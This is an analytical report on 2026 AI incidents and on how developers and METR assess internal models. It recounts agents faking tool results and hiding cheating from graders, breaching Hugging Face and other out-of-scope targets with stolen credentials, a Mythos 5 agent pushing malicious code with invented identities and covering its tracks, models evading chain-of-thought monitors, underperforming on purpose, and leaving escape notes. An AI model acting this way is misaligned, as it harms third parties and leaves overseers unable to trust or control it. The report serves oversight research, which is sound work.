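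Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. One declined to take part, while another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting servers. When an agent asked its peers whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

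Agents often helped each other to their own detriment. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results might be useful to the others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this training generalised to the improvised board. An agent tested alone, with no others to help or to urge it on, could not have shown this behaviour.

A mistaken belief about monitoring shaped much of what the agents did. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that would prove success. They could have passed by submitting these, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained by the intended route. OpenAI's setup had no such grader. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the imagined grader worked, whereas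 OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. METR automatically sorted 100 agents by main motive and classified roughly 60% as learning about the grader and 30% as looking for solutions, though the two motives were hard to separate.

The same belief led agents to tamper with the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had faked. All the fakes METR found were small tests. When agents reasoned about concealment, they mostly considered automated graders and security checks, and very rarely people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives but much less so about their abilities, since a technique for deceiving a grader might also deceive an investigator.

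METR relied on Sol agents to read most of this material. It found that these readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so METR's account may be too charitable. Almost all of its transcripts also came from agents that had used the board, so they are good evidence of how those agents reasoned but not of how the thousands of others behaved.

### How much the production setup changes behaviour

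After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this can happen over 100 times less often with a production harness and system prompt. One passage of its report refers to the ChatGPT harness, while another refers to the harness for Codex, its coding agent. In the second passage, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and compares the results with those from the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

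This is the most direct evidence available of how much the surroundings matter, but it is limited. OpenAI gives the ratio without the two underlying rates, and says the reduction "can" be that large without saying how often it is. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the reduction. A customer who uses the API with their own harness may not get the same protection.

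An invented baseline shows what such a reduction would mean for public testing. Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in 20% of research runs and 0.2% of runs in the production setup. The chance that 300 independent public trials all look clean is

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The public testers would therefore see nothing wrong about 55% of the time. In the research setup, 14 trials would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one compromise, while the public testers would need about 1,500 trials for the same chance.

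The reverse inference, from public trials to research use, is even weaker. By the earlier calculation for failed attempts, zero events in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the event rate in the production setup. If the research rate could be 100 times higher, its upper bound is 100%, so the trials don't rule out any research rate. The public result is still useful because it describes the system that customers use.

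OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on some of the agents' recorded actions. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. This result is about detection, while the 100-fold result is about how often the model attempts such actions. Multiplying the two to estimate the remaining risk could give too low a figure, because the attempts that still occur despite a good system prompt may be the hardest to spot.

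### UK AISI's tests without classifiers

In late July 2026, UK AISI did 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
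|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had ruled out even emailing a stranger because they considered it social engineering. A limit that one model observes in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model in another setting.

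Mythos 5 looks much worse than Sol in the table, but the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, and it left accounts and other material that later agents found. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of Sol's two actions was reusing an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Without that earlier agent, Sol might have taken one unsanctioned action or none.

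The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish without going beyond the intended task. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. Neither fact fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes independent tests in which Astra exceeded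 its permitted scope.

Another published figure for Astra is 60 of 499 challenges, or 12%. If testers run every challenge equally often and count a challenge whenever at least one run contains an attack, the share of challenges must be at least as high as the share of runs, which was 29.2%. The 12% must therefore come from different tests or a different way of counting, and comparing it with Sol's 6.3% would be a mistake.

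The 29.2% figure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol tried to attack the decoy in most cases and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. But in UK AISI's simulation, Astra took the forbidden action more than four times as often as Sol.

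All three results could be correct. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol may have attempted more attacks than its 6.3% suggests. A decoy on the network is also a different temptation from a route through somebody else's software, and the pre-release Astra may have differed from the final one. OpenAI's claim is well supported for the tests OpenAI ran, but it is unreliable as a general ranking of the two models.

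### Whether behaviour without safeguards is representative

OpenAI objected that evaluations with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". UK AISI agrees that its test conditions don't reflect what the public gets. For someone assessing the risk from ordinary customers' use, the objection is largely right, and the 100-fold result supports it.

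Developers themselves run models without production safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack them, and that it tests both internal and public models without cyber classifiers. The ExploitGym runs were an actual use of models on OpenAI's computers, and the agents caused damage outside the company. The rate of such behaviour without safeguards is the relevant one for estimating the risk from more runs of that kind.

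The settings may have been strange even by research standards, but the individual conditions don't seem rare. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. However, it also says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every problem has a proper solution, and its agents had improvised a message board during training in May. UK AISI's agents encountered faulty tasks within weeks. Customers also give agents jobs with missing files and broken tools, although usually with more safeguards and smaller budgets.

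The July results may no longer describe OpenAI's internal practice. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs for frontier models, and it now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra and similar models. These changes would alter the setting, so outsiders would need new results to know how much the rate has fallen.

### What raw reasoning adds

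A log of actions may show that an agent attacked a website but not whether the agent knew the website was real. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, told agents in a hacking exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real site, and a model broke into that site. OpenAI thinks the model mistook it for part of the simulation. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, often wrote that they were going beyond their task. The two cases need different remedies, but someone who could see only the network traffic would have had trouble telling them apart.

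Raw reasoning also lets investigators find behaviour that never led to an incident. OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training runs to learn when cheating had increased. It says its current monitor, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

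The Hugging Face agents were unusually open in their reasoning about their plan to fake tool results, apparently assuming that no grader would read it. METR suggests that this openness may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If a developer did penalise models for writing about cheating, the models might learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

A model's reasoning can also be misleading when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with Apollo Research of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

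Some of that improvement may have come from models getting better at recognising tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment in the same study. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed awareness of the test from its reasoning, and fewer when they added it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the 30-fold reduction would persist in real use.

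Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study that gave nine models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also labelled transcripts as tests too often. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

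Awareness of a test may make a model look less safe, because an agent that thinks its targets are fictional may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. UK AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Until that is clearer, the 10 runs reliably show what the agents did, but whether they were willing to harm real people remains uncertain.

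Investigators need experiments to find out which of the reasons an agent wrote down in its transcript affected its behaviour. They could rerun the model with one condition changed at a time, for example by removing the signs of a test or telling it plainly that the targets are real. METR could not do this for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

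Raw reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks without detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, a chain of thought with no admissions of wrongdoing is weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from Sol. Fewer admissions could mean that Astra does less wrong or that it writes less of it down, and investigators have to compare its reasoning with its actions to find out which.

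## Models used only inside their developers

Outsiders can't test an internal-only model, so they have to judge it from public evidence, such as a date in a system card, a mathematical proof or an interview with a worried employee. This evidence shows that some internal models are ahead of public ones, but it is a poor guide to how far ahead they are, because companies and their staff choose most of what becomes public.

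### Models awaiting release, held back or built for research

Some internal-only models are future products that staff use while the developer finishes its tests and safeguards. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Anthropic put the first version of Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026. That was at least six weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

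A developer may also hold back a model that it had planned to sell. OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to Reuters' summary of that story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without having released GPT-6.1 to customers. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had delayed GPT-6.1 to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

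Other models are for research. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI research model got past network restrictions and reached the internet while it was still in training.

The public usually learns least about research models. A model awaiting release will normally get a system card and some outside testing, while a research model may get neither, even if it is more capable or has weaker safeguards. But a model's category depends on its developer's intentions, which can change and which outsiders can't observe. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, which would make it both a model awaiting release and one held back.

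### Estimating the gap between internal and public models

If capability rises at a steady rate *g*, and the public gets each model a time *d* after staff do, the gap between internal and public models is roughly

*g* × *d*.

Outsiders can sometimes work out *d* from published dates. The date for Mythos gives a minimum, since it shows that staff had a version by 24 February. Such dates can mislead, however. Developers mostly write system cards for models they release, so the cards leave out shelved and research models, which may be the furthest ahead. The first internal version may also be weaker than the one the company finally sells, in which case counting from its first day of use exaggerates how long the public waited for the same abilities.

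The rate *g* is harder to find, but OpenAI published useful data on it in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the *log-perplexity* of the company's base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

−(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the newer model gives the correct token about 16% more probability on (geometric) average.

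*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A six-week lead meant a log-perplexity about 0.0025 lower at the old rate, and means one 0.018 lower at the new rate. By this measure, staff who get a model six weeks early are now as far ahead of the public as they would have been with a lead of almost ten months at the old rate, so an estimate of the gap in months means little without the rate of progress at the time.

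The new rate is based on less than a year of releases. OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement or compare the results with Anthropic's models. Log-perplexity describes the base model and leaves out what post-training adds. Pachocki admitted, according to the Free Press Journal, that nobody could have easily predicted which abilities would appear at which level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure of progress, which seems about right.

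The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, developed with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and had warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

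A checked proof is excellent evidence that the result is correct. It is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because readers may not know how much the mathematician contributed or how much computation the work took. They also see the successes without the failures. If a company gave a model 10,000 open problems and published only the 300 it solved, the list would look astonishing even though the model had failed 97% of the time. To estimate the gap between internal and public models from such results, somebody would have to give a public model the same problems, harness and computing budget. Even then, the gap might be smaller in fields where answers are harder to check, because developers can't train models as easily in those fields.

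Accidental public posts have the advantage that the company didn't select them. When OpenAI's long-horizon model ignored its instructions and submitted benchmark work on GitHub, anyone could compare the entry with others. But someone who saw it could easily have missed that it came from an unreleased model. Accidents also come only from models that have tools and get through their containment, so they overrepresent persistent agents in badly secured environments.

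Incident disclosures prove that a model could do at least what it did under the conditions of that incident, but they don't always show a capability gap between internal and public models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. Its involvement is evidence about reduced safeguards and an unusual setup, not about a more capable secret model.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

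OpenAI's disclosures of three incidents took very different lengths of time:

| Incident | Date | OpenAI's disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model posts to GitHub | 11 May or earlier | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended |
| Research model reaches the internet | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

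Transformer reported the GitHub delay and points out that OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematics two months before it disclosed the misbehaviour. During those two months, people who relied on OpenAI's announcements knew about the mathematics but not the misbehaviour.

Hugging Face published its own account of the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found this out on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Because Hugging Face had already investigated and gone public, OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet for long. The GitHub post put no such pressure on OpenAI. In September, OpenAI quickly disclosed that its research model had escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes an incident report that linked the escape to a pause in training. The company was under intense scrutiny by then, so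 its speed isn't good evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

The average disclosure delay for known incidents will look too short because it leaves out incidents that companies never disclose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the three incidents in the table are a small sample. But the figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit and depends on what he counts as a loss of control.

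### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reports on debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

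Some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios didn't name these employees or include a response from executives to that accusation.

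An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models even if that hurt the company, and gave the delayed pretraining of a recent model as an example. In the published replies, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied the size of the capability gap.

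Outsiders can check parts of the story against other evidence:

| Claim by Axios's sources | Evidence from elsewhere | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models are far more capable than public ones | Mathematical proofs by unreleased models | The size of the gap, and whether it is as large in other fields |
| They are difficult or impossible to control in tests | OpenAI's incidents in July and September | How often control fails, and whether it is ever "impossible" |
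| Some hide their reasoning or invent cover stories | GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to | Whether newer models do this without being told |
| Many employees think the models can't be safely released | 1,386 staff at frontier AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI | How many employees hold this view at each company |

The letter described in Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) is weak support for the last claim. Its signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of regulating the pace of AI, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Signing it was hardly an act of dissent, since the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

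Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to have been misled by one person with a grievance. But alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and several sources may have been repeating the same internal discussion. It is also unclear which public models they were using for comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 a week before the article appeared, so a source who spoke before then might have been comparing an internal model with an older product. The article is good evidence of serious concern inside both companies, but it can't be used to measure the gap between internal and public models.

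### Why internal use is risky without a release

Stix and colleagues argued in a 2025 report for Apollo Research that keeping a model internal could be dangerous in two main ways. In the first, a company uses a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, to automate AI research. The model influences its successors, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. By the time the company tests a later model for release, people may already have lost control. In the second, a company uses automated research to build up enormous power without outsiders noticing, and the usual checks, including democratic ones, no longer work.

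Part of the first scenario is already happening. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had increased the share of computing power it used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude had written over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Models have also contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, although OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, as The Free Press Journal reports. In November, Amodei thought AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

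Evidence that a model would use such work for its own ends is much weaker. Reuters reported, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. That is a crude form of what Stix and colleagues feared, but the report doesn't show that any later model read the notes or changed because of them.

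A model could also sabotage research in small ways, such as by hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards an approach that won't work. This would be hard to catch because the researchers don't already know the right answer. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four models for this, but newer models have done much more work inside their developers since then.

Theft matters more for an internal model than a public one if the internal model is more capable. A thief with the weights can also run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic has since dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and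 moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These measures should help, but the number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

Misuse by insiders is the least documented of these risks. The July and September incidents involved models going beyond their instructions, not staff abusing them. But some employees can use helpful-only variants, and a malicious employee could ask one to help plan a cyberattack.

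Internal models may also have far more access than a customer's chatbot. OpenAI's staff can let them use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure, according to a summary of a post that OpenAI published on 18 November. A model that misbehaves with this access could leak confidential data or interfere with the systems used to train and monitor other models.

### Pauses in internal work

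That post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is OpenAI's own account of how it controls models from training to release. It covers the pause that followed the September escape, when the research model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to get limited internet access. Infobae reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

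The September pause was separate from the one in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the August pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. The September pause was shorter but also covered evaluation. Both pauses interrupted development rather than just withholding a finished product from customers.

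OpenAI has since cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Control Room works through the computing system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. A person or a monitor still has to notice the problem in time.

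Anthropic's pause was narrower, since smaller-scale research continued. It is also hard to verify because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. A false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, which is a good reason to believe the company did move the date, even if outsiders can't check by how much.

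### The dispute over delaying release

Developers have the strongest case for holding a model back when people could misuse it to do serious harm. For example, if defenders are the first to get a model as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos 5, they can fix flaws before attackers can use the model. A delay also makes sense if a model doesn't reliably stay within its instructions, since every new customer would give it another chance to cause damage.

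*Beware delaying public deployment*, written around June 2026, argues that developers shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It reasons that a model used internally for AI research could shape the goals of the successor it helps build. If those goals are bad, a safety test before the successor's release may come too late, because a sufficiently capable model could hide its faults, escape or persuade people to release it. Delay also leaves the public without a model that could help with safety research or coordination, and with less chance to see how quickly AI is improving.

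If log-perplexity keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a four-month delay in releasing a model would put the public about 0.05 further behind, around two-thirds of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the size of the jump, because equal falls in log-perplexity don't necessarily bring equal changes in what a model can do. When the company released the model, society would have to adapt to the whole change at once.

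The author is tentative, and accepts that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because people may learn to defend themselves better if they deal with each new model as it arrives. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which speeds up the race. Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use.

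The discussion of Mythos is one weak point. The author would have released the model soon after training because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high threshold for delaying a release. A model that made browser exploits easy to develop could do a great deal of harm while falling far below that threshold, and preventing that harm might justify a few months' delay.

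The argument is much stronger against a company that withholds a model from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one. It hardly applies to OpenAI's long-horizon model, since OpenAI suspended internal access too, or to Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which slows development itself. Judging the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would require knowing whether OpenAI's researchers kept using the model, and for what.

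Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts. The AI Futures author would have companies release a model publicly before using it for AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. A 14-day wait would achieve this only if the public release came within those 14 days, and Mythos's public release took about four months.

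A developer can also release the model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. This gives the public nearly all of the model's skill at ordinary programming before every risk is solved, but it does less to prepare people for the blocked abilities.

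## Examining a developer's internal use from outside the company

Outsiders who depend on announcements, leaks and accidents can't choose what they learn about internal models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine theirs more directly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

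### From private access to a public report

METR assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It worked in four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. It also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
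3. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and released it on 19 May.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

METR assessed companies instead of single models. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that testing a model by itself misses everything that depends on the company's technical setup, including how good its security is. The same model could be fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another that gave it more permissions.

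METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). Means and motive correspond roughly to capability and propensity. Opportunity includes both the safeguards and the permissions that staff give their agents.

### Means

The agents did best where they could easily check their own progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding a program or finding vulnerabilities. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable models finished almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, even ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

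The models were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the models could have had slight skill, but they were clearly not experts. When agents tried to act covertly in tests, they made obvious mistakes, such as offering incoherent justifications.

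A public tester could have found this pattern of strengths and weaknesses using only the released models. For example, 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. But a public tester couldn't have known whether the unreleased models had the same weaknesses, and couldn't have written Rein's test without seeing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside.

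### Motive

Agents often cheated when a task was very hard. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was difficult enough. In two other cases 80,000 Hours takes from the report, one agent disabled the timer that measured its program's speed, and another obtained the answer key but deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might expose the cheating.

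In the case closest to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account it had access to was out of credit. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, then found a free AI model online and used that instead. An agent that needed more computing power to finish its task might similarly start extra copies of itself.

"Motive" is a stronger word than the evidence requires. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or forbidden actions to complete a task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

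A public tester with API access and a hard enough task could have discovered the cheating, because Opus 4.6 was on sale throughout the assessment period. System cards also report similar behaviour. 80,000 Hours quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor. But a public tester could not have established the absence of power-seeking, because customers have no way of knowing whether an internal agent has tried to seize power. METR drew partly on incidents that companies had reported to it in private, and even it could know only about incidents that the companies had noticed and were willing to share.

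### Opportunity

Staff often let agents use the staff's own tools and permissions, which can include starting jobs on the company's cloud computers. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail against a determined agent.

Rein's job inside Anthropic was to act as a malicious model and try to start a rogue deployment. He concluded that a misaligned model could get away with some individual actions but would need many of them to achieve much. He expected the company to catch such a model within a few days, or weeks at most. METR adds that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes the way they can read a model's chain of thought.

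That comparison works only if models need to write their plans down. METR had information about the models' architecture showing that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without a chain of thought. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training would have made the reasoning less trustworthy.

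A tester with access only to the released models could not have reached any of the main findings on opportunity. They can measure how well a public model performs with its reasoning switched off, but they can't see the permissions that staff give to agents, the monitors that check those agents, or the architecture of an unreleased model.

The evidence on opportunity is also uneven across the companies. An Anthropic employee had arranged Rein's work separately from the risk assessment, and METR hadn't done similar work at the other companies. Anthropic's weaknesses are better documented because it let someone look for them, which isn't evidence that its security was worse.

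### METR's conclusion about rogue deployments

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

80,000 Hours leaves out the important word "plausibly" when it says that models "now have" all three. METR did not report that an agent had started a rogue deployment at any of the companies. The reassuring half of the conclusion assumes that the company notices something wrong and makes a serious effort to respond, so it doesn't cover cases where nobody investigates.

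Public testing alone could have supported the much weaker claim that released models cheat on hard tasks and can do enough engineering to set up more copies of an agent. Whether they could do so unnoticed inside a particular company depends on that company's systems.

### Reviewing a case that the developer wrote

METR chose its own arguments in the Frontier Risk Report. In other reviews, a developer argues that its models are safe and METR checks the argument. The first of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The next Opus model reviewed this way was Opus 4.6, and its report shows more clearly what such a review can change.

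Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered eight ways this could happen, including the model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping with its own weights. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

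METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought parts of the argument were weak. It worried that Opus 4.6 could recognise the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better in them. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

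Five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR pointed out that they might have felt under pressure. Even if the final answers were sincere and the 16 were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who disagreed would be

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%.

Based on the original answers, the share would be 31%. An outsider could have raised this objection without privileged access, because Anthropic had published those answers in the system card.

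Other points depended on private information. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

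METR says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of an internal-only model don't have that reassurance, so they have to rely more on tests and on what the developer tells them.

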